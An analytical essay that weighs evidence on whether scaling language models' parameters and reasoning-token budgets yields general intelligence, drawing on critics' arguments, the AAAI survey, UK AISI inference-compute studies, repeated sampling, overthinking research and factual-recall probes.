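Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, so he doesn't accept a higher benchmark score as proof of greater intelligence. The model's training may have covered more tasks like those on the test. Chollet would test systems on tasks that nobody could have prepared them for. His 2019 paper suggested that a system able to solve such tasks might search for a small program that fits the few examples given, instead of relying on what it had stored.

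Sutton makes a related point about mathematics. If only one method solves every problem of a certain type, a model that finds it hasn't shown that it generalises well, because nothing else would have worked. He adds that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, finds a solution to the training problems but doesn't favour one that carries over to new problems. When models do generalise, he says, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. Patel responds with the example of programming, where many designs meet the same specification and models increasingly pick ones that experienced programmers like. Sutton may be right that researchers deserve the credit, but if they can keep finding adjustments that work, users still get models that generalise.

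Chollet's best-known complaint is that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated it in October 2026, but he made the remark in 2024, before the first reasoning models, so it is a poor guide to his view of current ones. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the foundation he co-founded, is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model can't learn new skills at all. His remaining objection is to the amount of training behind those skills.

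Sutskever, who played a leading part in showing that scale works, now calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and believes a new age of research has begun, though with much bigger computers than the last one. He told Patel in November 2025 that scaling up another hundredfold would make a difference but wouldn't transform what models can do. His main complaint is that models generalise poorly. According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), he thinks they excel at particular tasks but fail when the setting changes, and he favours learning mechanisms and internal feedback more like those of the brain.

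Sutskever doesn't oppose scaling itself. When the chip maker NVIDIA invested a reported $5 billion in his company, Safe Superintelligence, in July 2026, he said that the company now had research worth scaling and would have the computers to do it. The company keeps that research secret, but NVIDIA got a rare look at it before investing. That is some evidence that the research has substance, though NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to win over a laboratory that had relied mainly on Google's chips. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be near. If that product is a language model, Sutskever's position is close to the moderate version of the optimists' case, in which scale works once developers have added the right ingredients.

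### Errors at every size

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has made the same prediction for longer than most. In March 2022 he argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He said scaling laws describe how well models predict words rather than how well they understand. He also said the laws are observations that may stop holding, like the decades-long trend in computer chips. Many leading figures mocked him, including LeCun, who has since said that scaling language models won't reach human-level AI.

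The fullest statement of his case here is *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, February 2025). His main example was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that had used 15 times the computing power of its predecessor but still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. When Marcus tried it, it invented an earthquake in Montana and couldn't label the main parts of a bicycle. He expected more reasoning tokens to help for a while on some problems. But he noticed that every company showed off the same kinds of test, in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate huge amounts of data with verified answers. He doubted that the method would work as well in the open-ended real world.

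The observation about errors is true but hard to use as a test, since a critic can find mistakes in any system. Errors would count against scaling if their rate on tasks of a given difficulty stopped falling as models and budgets grew. A model can become more reliable at every length of task and still fail too often to do long tasks unsupervised, as seems to be the case with Astra. Marcus's point about verified answers is stronger because it makes a testable prediction, that progress will be much slower on work nobody can check automatically.

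The 2025 article calls for "genuinely new ideas" without naming one, but Marcus has long favoured neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and concepts that a program can manipulate. Yuan Cao, who runs the company Unreasonable Labs, is trying something similar. He compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has some holes. He told Transformer that because a trained model's design and weights are fixed, it can recombine what it has learned but can't produce truly new ideas on its own.

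In one demonstration, an engineer asked the company's system for a sheet that was strong, flexible and light. It proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing, and the company says the design worked. But when the article's author and her editor gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had also been publishing papers on such structures for decades. The demonstration therefore gives little reason to think the system needed its symbolic part.

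Marcus and Sutton both think language models won't suffice, but for incompatible reasons, and they would take the field in nearly opposite directions. Marcus wants more built-in structure, while Sutton told Patel that simple, general methods such as learning and search had "totally won" against systems that relied on human knowledge.

### Does a longer text only enlarge a cache?

Other critics blame the network's architecture. In *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* (Live Science, 2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the basic problem is relying on large feedforward circuits, in which signals go through once from input to output. For example, a short program can find a connected group of stones in Go, whatever its size, by starting with one stone, visiting its neighbours of the same colour, then their neighbours, and repeating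 until there are none left. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can't repeat a step indefinitely, so it has to approximate this procedure with separate patterns for many cases. Russell thinks this is why the circuits have to be so large, need so much data and still have gaps. He cites ordinary players who easily beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

In an online exchange in July 2025, one participant suggested that people disappointed with software that AI had written for them might not be using enough tokens. A critic replied that each forward pass is isolated, with no memory it can read and write and no way to put a step aside and return to it. The critic added, "You're not scaling reasoning, you're scaling cache size." The first participant answered that when a model works in a loop, its context is its memory, and that it can make a plan, see it fail, run an experiment and write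 a better plan.

The critic's claim is too strong. Attention to the stored keys and values of earlier tokens is a form of selective recall. The model can't erase an earlier mistake from its context, but it can write a correction and use it when generating later tokens.

Whatever a layer computes can reach only higher layers in later passes. For a result from the top of the network to return to the bottom, the model has to output it as a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. Long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the previous one are subject to this limit.

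The objection therefore roughly holds for tokens a model reads, but not for tokens it writes. A longer document gives the network more to look up, but it still computes the first token of its answer in the same number of layers. Writing more tokens supplies the repetition that a single pass lacks. This also answers Russell's objection, provided the model can write enough tokens to spell out the steps and makes few enough mistakes along the way.

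By the end of the exchange, the first participant said the claim had never been that tokens alone were enough, and the critic concluded that the surrounding loop was doing the reasoning. That conclusion depends partly on how one divides credit between the model and the loop. The loop can be a few lines of code that run the model's commands and add the output to its context, and then it is odd to credit the loop with the plan. The critic also said that a human still had to act as scheduler and debugger. That was a fair description of much AI programming in mid-2025, but models have since learned to work unattended for hours.

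### "Branches" and collapse

A blunter counterclaim is that adding parameters merely branches a model that collapses at low token counts. It resembles Cao's net and Russell's description of large circuits as "a glorified lookup table", but it can't be tested as worded because its terms are ambiguous. "Branch" isn't a technical term here and could mean a stored fact, a rule for a special case or an alternative continuation of a text. "Collapse" could mean dropping to the level of guessing or doing somewhat worse. "Low token counts" could mean a short context, few reasoning tokens or little training text.

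The case that language models are a dead end includes two claims that researchers can test separately. Let A(N, T) be the accuracy of a model with N parameters that may write up to T reasoning tokens. One claim is about how A changes as N grows, and the other is about A when T is small.

| | What parameters add | What happens with few tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | More parameters let a model store more patterns but don't improve its reasoning on unfamiliar problems | On problems that take several steps, a model with few reasoning tokens does hardly better than guessing, whatever its size |
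| Keep the same | Training text, training method and T | The model and the problems |
| Change | N | T, then repeat with other values of N |
| Evidence for it | Larger models recall more facts but solve no more unfamiliar problems | Accuracy falls to chance at about the same T for small and large models |
| Evidence against it | Larger models also solve more unfamiliar problems, or longer ones | Accuracy falls gradually, or larger models keep more of it |

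Either claim could be true without the other. Larger models might reason better yet still need room to write out their reasoning, or they might only store more and still answer many questions immediately because they have seen similar ones. With the word "merely", the slogan makes the claim about parameters, which a lack of tokens does not support.

Testing that claim takes care, because developers usually give a larger model more layers and training text as well as more parameters. More layers mean more steps of computation per token, which is different from more storage. An experiment that changes all three together can't show which one caused the result.

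Optimists also expect a model to do worse with fewer tokens, since they think of tokens as working hours. Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads but can do it on paper. A collapse with few tokens would therefore count against general intelligence only if it affected problems that a capable person can solve without writing anything down, or if it persisted after the model's tokens were restored.

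### What researchers told the AAAI

The most-cited evidence that experts side with the critics is a survey of 475 people from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. The society published it in March 2025 along with a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of those surveyed, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

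The question was about scaling up all current approaches, although Live Science presented the result as a verdict on language models. Anyone who doubts that scaling everything will work should also doubt that scaling language models alone will. But someone who expects AGI from language models plus one or two new training methods could also have answered "unlikely", because the question was only about scaling up what already existed. The 76% is therefore evidence against the strong version of the optimists' claim, but little evidence for or against the moderate one.

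According to van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, so they weren't a cross-section of the people who build the largest models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 53% were in North America. Academics may be more sceptical because they have no product to sell, or because they have less experience with the most expensive systems, but the survey results don't establish which. The accompanying panel of 24 researchers said that current systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously and lack a structured memory of past events. Two of these three shortcomings are also central to Sutton's complaint.

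The survey's biggest weakness is its age. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. Live Science's article cited GPT-5's absence as a sign of stagnation, but OpenAI released it later that year. The meaning of "current approach" has also changed since then. The figure reflects what a mostly academic group believed in early 2025, and it would be a mistake to use it as a measure of expert opinion in late 2026.

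Doubts persist inside the companies that scale language models the most. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview quoted by Transformer in 2026 that existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation". He gave a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

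## Does accuracy keep rising as the token budget grows?

Accuracy on some tests keeps rising until a model has used tens of millions of tokens, but on others it barely improves even when the budget grows several hundredfold. The difference depends largely on how the model uses its tokens and on whether the model or anything else can recognise a right answer.

### Ways to spend tokens

*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) sorts test-time scaling methods into long chains of thought, correction over several turns, parallel sampling and tree search. In a long chain of thought, the model keeps working, and each token can build on all the earlier ones. With correction over several turns, the model submits an answer, gets a response and tries again.

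In parallel sampling, the program runs the model many times on the same problem. The attempts differ because the program picks each token partly at random. It then chooses among the answers by taking the most common one or passing every attempt to a checker.

Tree search works on partial answers. In one version, beam search, the program keeps a fixed number of partial answers, extends each one, keeps the best results and repeats. This works well if there is a reliable way to judge a partial answer. AlphaGo Zero had a network trained to estimate who would win from any position, but ordinary beam search ranks partial answers by the probability the model assigns to their text, and probable text can be wrong.

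In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested beam search, which develops several partial answers at once and keeps the most promising, with eight open models on contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Keeping more partial answers used more tokens, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. With the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply when the search kept more than two partial answers.

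### Many attempts need a checker

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, because the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1%, that chance is about 63% for 100 attempts, 87% for 200 and 95% for 300. But on average only one attempt in a hundred is right, so something has to find it among the 99 wrong ones.

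Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how many more problems language models solve when given up to 10,000 attempts at each. They counted a problem as covered if any attempt solved it. On a set of real software bugs, with unit tests checking the fixes, one open model fixed 15.9% with a single attempt and 56% with 250. The best system limited to one attempt fixed 43% at the time.

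Coverage often rose smoothly as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold, which the formula alone may not suggest. For a single problem with p = 1%, the curve is nearly flat after a few hundred attempts. But a benchmark contains problems with very different values of p. Problems at 1% are solved within a few hundred attempts, while those at 0.01% take tens of thousands, so each tenfold increase in attempts solves another group of problems.

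If a model has no chance of solving a problem on any one attempt, more attempts don't help. The researchers tested eight small Pythia models, which had probably seen little code in training, on programming contest problems. None solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

The need for a checker is clearest in mathematics. When Llama-3-8B, a small open model, went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem, its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The researchers also tried to pick one answer per problem without access to the correct answers, by voting or with a reward model, a second network trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Even with 10,000 attempts, these methods chose a wrong answer for more than half of the problems the model had solved.

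Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time. A vote among a thousand attempts would almost never be right. If no wrong answer came up more than 10% of the time, the same vote would almost always be right. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting accuracy approaches a limit as attempts increase, and that the limit depends only on how the model distributes its answers. Ties aside, the limit is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. Voting therefore removes random mistakes but not systematic ones. Weighting the votes with a reward model that is better than random raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

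Coverage can also exaggerate a model's ability, because the researchers checked only the final answer. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters covered 57% of the same mathematics set in 10,000 attempts, up from 0.27% with one attempt. Some of that was presumably luck, since many of the answers are short numbers. Luck seems to matter less for stronger models. When the researchers read 105 of Llama-3-8B's correct solutions to easier problems, they found valid reasoning in over 90%. A proof assistant avoids the problem by checking every step. Unit tests are less dependable, and for 11.3% of the software bugs they gave inconsistent results on the same code.

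### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

The repeated-sampling results come from models that are now old. The most useful evidence on recent models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

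Each model worked in a loop, with a command line and Python if the task needed them. Compaction began when its context passed 130,000 tokens. It could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half of the runs, it received only the message "Your answer has been saved". In the other half, the feedback showed whether each answer was right (or, in the medical test, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the run. Each model ran five times per task under each condition.

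The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual published budget and the study's limit. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Test | Tasks | Token budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
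| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 86 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (difficult medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The gains aren't directly comparable because the token budget grew by very different factors. On TerminalBench it less than doubled, but the gain per doubling was larger than on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, since a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference.

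The low figure for SWE-Bench Pro also depends on the starting budget. In AISI's companion article, *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software tests. Most of the benefit of a large budget came before 16 million tokens, and results at the usual published budget already included it.

The study also drew on earlier AISI experiments in computer security, which tested ten models on 71 self-contained hacking tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that about 8% of tasks were solved only after the budget passed 10 million tokens. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, three of five models were still improving at the 100-million-token limit. The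 weakest had stopped improving early, and the strongest levelled off after completing most of the 32 steps.

### What counted as a success

These curves measure something closer to coverage than to ordinary accuracy, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. A user would normally get only the last answer. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most tests, particularly HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept the right answer once they found it. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some tests.

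The curves can't fall because a run still counts as successful after its first success, whatever the model does next. The study can therefore show that a larger budget gave a model more chances to succeed, but its main results don't measure whether the extra work also turned correct answers into wrong ones.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget raised accuracy by 15.5 points when models learned whether they were right and by 8.3 points when they didn't. Models typically made a long series of short attempts, and it took 12 or 13 submissions to get most of the benefit. In part this is repeated sampling with a perfect checker, which someone facing an unanswered question in history or chemistry wouldn't have. The researchers did remove the multiple-choice questions, so models couldn't try every option.

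On FrontierMath, by contrast, the gain was almost the same with feedback (11.9 points) as without it (11.4 points). This looks more like the benefit of longer work that optimists describe. But there are only 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is fewer than one and a half extra problems per model. The researchers give a margin of ±11.0 points for the gain. They also warn that newer models may have seen some of the problems in training, since the problems are public.

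Most failed runs in this study ended before using up their token budget, which weakens the optimists' second premise, that a failure may only mean that the budget ran out. The software stopped a run when the model submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row. Among failed runs in which the model received feedback, this rule ended about 86% on FrontierMath, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro. The model had plenty of tokens left in these runs but kept giving equivalent answers, even though the software prompted it after each failed answer to try a substantially different approach. The premise fits TerminalBench better, where 39% of the failed runs used up their tokens.

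These figures come from one simple setup. A better setup might help a stuck model make progress again, for example by having several copies try different approaches. But a larger budget alone would have done little for most of these runs.

### What newer models do with a larger budget

The optimists' third premise was that stronger models keep benefiting from extra tokens for longer. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by splitting the improvement from one model to the next into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solved in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often it solved the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many tokens it needed to solve them.

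Newer models had greater reach on all six tests in this analysis, including the hacking tasks. They were also more reliable on every test except HealthBench. They were more efficient on only four tests, the exceptions being FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. So the newer models improved mainly by solving harder problems and solving them more consistently. But AISI reports that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

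Newer models also levelled off at larger token budgets, but only on some benchmarks. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models mostly kept improving as the budget grew. On TerminalBench and the hacking tasks, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The third premise therefore holds for mathematics and computer work, where a model can test its ideas as it goes, but not for medical advice.

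Comparing one long run with ten short ones that split the same total budget gives further evidence on whether long work is more than repeated guessing. The researchers counted a task as solved if any of the ten short runs succeeded. Using ten runs this way raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On the other three tests it added only 3 to 6 points, and only when the total budget was near its limit.

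On all five tests, newer models benefited less from splitting the token budget into shorter runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. If a long run were a series of independent guesses, it shouldn't matter much whether the model made them in one run or ten. The better results from the long run suggest that these models were building on their earlier work, though this is again based on only 12 problems.

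### What steady gains cost

Most of these gains look steady only on a particular kind of chart. The philosopher Toby Ord explained the problem in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). When OpenAI introduced o1, it showed accuracy rising in a nearly straight line as computation increased, but the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the computation by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart has the form

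S = a + b log₁₀ C

where S is the score, C is the computation used, and b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. Adding n points means multiplying C by 10 to the power n/b. If b is 10, then 10 more points cost ten times as much, 20 cost a hundred times as much and 30 cost a thousand times as much. AISI found this pattern in its security tests, where each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points.

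Ord points out that brute force typically needs exponentially more computation as accuracy rises. The coverage curves in *Large Language Monkeys*, which come only from repeated attempts, also look fairly straight between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force, but he couldn't confirm this from OpenAI's chart because its computation axis had no numbers. He made a similar complaint about o3, which scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. o3 used more than a thousand times as much computation as the cheapest version of o1, and it cost about $3,000 to do a task that an untrained person would do for $3.

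Eleven months later, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* extended the argument to longer tasks. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly rate. By his reading of METR's chart, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which he took to be a human engineer's rate. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. He argued that if this continued, METR's trend would show what is possible rather than what is practical.

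Ord called this moderate evidence, cautioning that the chart covered few models and that METR seems to have estimated the prices for OpenAI's newer models from those of o1. This may have made the newer models look several times too expensive.

The main reply is that longer tasks take more work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that an eight-hour job also costs eight times as much as a one-hour job when a person does it. He argues that a model's usefulness depends on its cost as a fraction of the human cost. If a new model does longer tasks at the same fraction, each task costs more but the model is no less competitive. Rising cost is a problem only when better performance requires a larger fraction. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came without such an increase, but he illustrates the point with invented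 data.

Ord replied that real models do even better at first than Greenblatt assumed. At low budgets, some models' time horizons grow much faster than their costs, and poor returns set in later. He still found that models with longer horizons tended to have a higher minimum hourly cost. Greenblatt objected that METR's curves show how models perform when their runs are cut short, not how they could perform if told they had a small budget. An agent that leaves part of a task until the end will appear incapable of it when stopped at half the budget. Ord accepted this point, which makes his hourly figures less reliable.

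AISI's later data support Greenblatt on how much work a task needs. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week's work would take billions. The pattern held even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasteful runs alone don't explain it.

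The straight lines could also appear without brute force if longer tasks need more tokens. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of tasks that take a person about one minute, ten minutes, a hundred minutes and so on. If an agent needs tokens in proportion to a task's length, each tenfold increase in the budget lets it complete one more group, and the score rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Repeated guessing can produce the same line, so the shape of the curve doesn't show whether a model is working efficiently. To find out, researchers have to compare its cost with a person's on the same tasks.

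Ord suggested comparing models by looking for a higher plateau or a steeper line. By that standard, the newer models in the AISI study made real progress on mathematics, command-line work and hacking, where they reached higher scores and mostly gained more from each tenfold increase in the token budget. Their lines on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro were not clearly steeper.

Large budgets also cost less than one might expect from the token counts. In AISI's security tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If prices fall at the rates Genewein and colleagues cite, a result that costs ten times too much today will become affordable in 11 to 17 months. Ord's argument is therefore a reason to expect a delay between when a model can do something and when it is worth paying for. Cost would be a lasting obstacle only if some abilities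 needed budgets that grow faster than prices fall.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More tokens can also make a model's answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to elicit this effect. In one, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code instead of probabilities, accuracy fell to about 80%.

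In its reasoning, the model often considered the simple answer, but went wrong when it returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use everything in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 was better at ignoring distractions but was misled by familiar wording. When the researchers worded the counting question like a famous paradox, o3 seemed to assume the question was hard. It did better when extra distractions made the paradox harder to recognise.

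Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one, they asked for more or less reasoning, so the request probably caused any change in accuracy. In the other, they let the model choose, took five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method gave some of the most dramatic results, including a drop in accuracy from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1 with five distractions. But a model may write more because it is already confused, in which case the extra length didn't cause the error. R1 showed no such drop when it was asked for more or less reasoning.

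The problem doesn't affect every task, since the same models stayed accurate with long reasoning on ordinary arithmetic tests. When the models predicted students' grades from data about their lives, longer reasoning made some of them rely on plausible but irrelevant details. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

Whether long reasoning helps also depends on how hard the problem is and how developers trained the model. Agarwal and colleagues compared short and long attempts at the same problems. For Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, short attempts were more accurate on easy problems (75% against 63%), but long ones were more accurate on hard problems (45% against 22%). For DeepSeek-R1, short attempts were more accurate on both. The researchers suspect the two models differ because of their reinforcement learning methods, since some methods train models to stay coherent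 for longer. These comparisons have the same weakness as the second method above, because the models chose the lengths.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's chain of reasoning after each step and made the model answer immediately. They found that models often reached the right answer early and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. Stopping the first time they were right would have raised the models' accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. In 4,842 cases where a model lost a right answer, the usual causes were faulty logic and misreading the image in the question, while arithmetic errors were rare.

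This comparison overstates how much of the loss could be recovered, because only someone who already knows the answer can stop a model at exactly the right moment. It also gives the model many chances to be right by luck, much as counting any correct submission does. But Caldarella and colleagues note that the effect was about twice as common on open questions as on multiple-choice ones, where lucky guesses are easier, which suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation.

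Reasoning still helped overall in these experiments. On one set of illustrated mathematics problems, the model R1-VL scored 26.2% without reasoning and 52.8% with its usual reasoning. It would have scored 68.5% if it had always stopped reasoning at the best point. It lost some right answers by reasoning too long, but reasoning gained it far more.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026) reports a similar pattern for six models. Accuracy at the end of the reasoning was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak, and a large part of the reasoning came after that peak. Most later steps changed nothing, and the rest did harm more often than good. Some of the drop is unavoidable because the researchers found the peak separately for each run, and a measurement that fluctuates will usually end below its highest point.

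Thinking too long may not be the only problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises studies in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and one in which the best length becomes shorter as models become more capable. But it also cites evidence from another study that models give up on promising ideas too soon. In that study, wrong answers contained 225% more tokens than right ones and far more switches between lines of thought. A long chain of reasoning can therefore contain many unfinished attempts, and cutting it short wouldn't fix that.

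A large budget isn't harmful in itself, since a model can stop before it has used all its tokens, but deciding when to stop is difficult. Caldarella and colleagues found that methods for ending the reasoning early cut up to half of the unnecessary text but did not prevent models from abandoning right answers. To keep a right answer, a model has to identify it as right, which is the same task a checker performs when it picks one success out of a hundred attempts.

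## What added parameters contribute

The claim that added parameters merely "branch" a model can mean at least three things. A larger model might store more facts, such as the year a university opened. It might store more special-case rules, each for a narrow kind of problem. Or, if it is a mixture of experts, it might have more sub-networks for its router to select from. All three happen to some extent, so the dispute is over whether size also improves reasoning.

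### Stored facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) used 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts to measure how much models remember. The hardest questions are about the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. Models can't derive such answers by reasoning, so they have to store them. Recording the year a museum opened, if it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, takes about 9 bits whatever the network's design. Earlier studies found that networks store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the number of facts a model recalls puts a lower limit on its size.

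Li tested 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

A = α log₁₀ N + β

In the fit, each tenfold increase in a model's parameters raises the share of questions it answers correctly by about 16 percentage points. The gains are logarithmic because a few facts appear very often on the internet while most appear rarely, and a model has to grow by a large factor to learn the next group of rare facts.

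On this test, newer models have almost no advantage over older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, recall at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trend on reasoning tests is very different. Li cites a proposed "densing law", under which the ability developers can fit into each parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If factual recall followed that law, it would have risen by 1.3 points a month.

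Reasoning tokens don't supply missing facts. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning raised recall by an average of 2.3 points. The benefit was greatest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure ones.

Li also used the line in reverse to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, but Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code for *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026) and found two serious problems. Li had subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and the code then raised any negative average to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess a lot, so this adjustment lifted the smallest from about −0.39 to 0.05 and barely affected large ones. The line became flatter, so a given increase in score implied a larger increase in model size.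 Ten extra points corresponded to 4.8 times as many parameters with the adjustment and 2.3 times as many without it.

The other problem was that 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. For example, the only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in was Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence present this figure as proof of how fragile the method is, not as the model's true size. Li's current version removes 89 flawed questions and the penalty for wrong answers. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, so the method narrows the size only to a tenfold range.

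The relationship between size and recall held after these corrections. Benjamin and Lawrence found a slope of around 0.15 in every reasonable subset of the open models and confirmed that recall at a given size hasn't improved over time. Li's method of choosing questions favours finding a link between size and recall, because it discarded any question that a larger reference model missed and a smaller one got right. But an independent study in 2023 had already found a nearly straight-line relationship within a single family of models.

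Larger models therefore store more facts, as the sceptics say. The sceptics also gain some support if developers keep fitting the same reasoning ability into smaller models, because much of what the largest models add may well then be knowledge. But a larger model may still reason better than a small one when both are trained with today's methods.

### Special-case rules

The best-known evidence that models rely on collections of narrow rules comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced several language models' answers to short arithmetic problems to a fairly small set of neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the probability of matching answers. For 226 − 68, for example, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 would favour 158 along with its neighbours, and other neurons would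 narrow the choice further. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than remembering whole problems or following a proper algorithm.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) later found a more systematic method in three mid-sized models, some of which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined. The models represent each number as a point on a helix, which records both the number's size and its position in repeating cycles such as the last digit. To add two numbers, a model combines their positions, much as one adds hours on a clock face, and converts the result into an answer. This one procedure covers every pair of numbers in the range tested. The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels, since neurons that respond to ranges and remainders are plausible components of such a procedure.

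Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported a mixture of memorization and general computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the answer while another found its last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The second path resembles an entry in a lookup table, but the model also used it in quite different settings, including working out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

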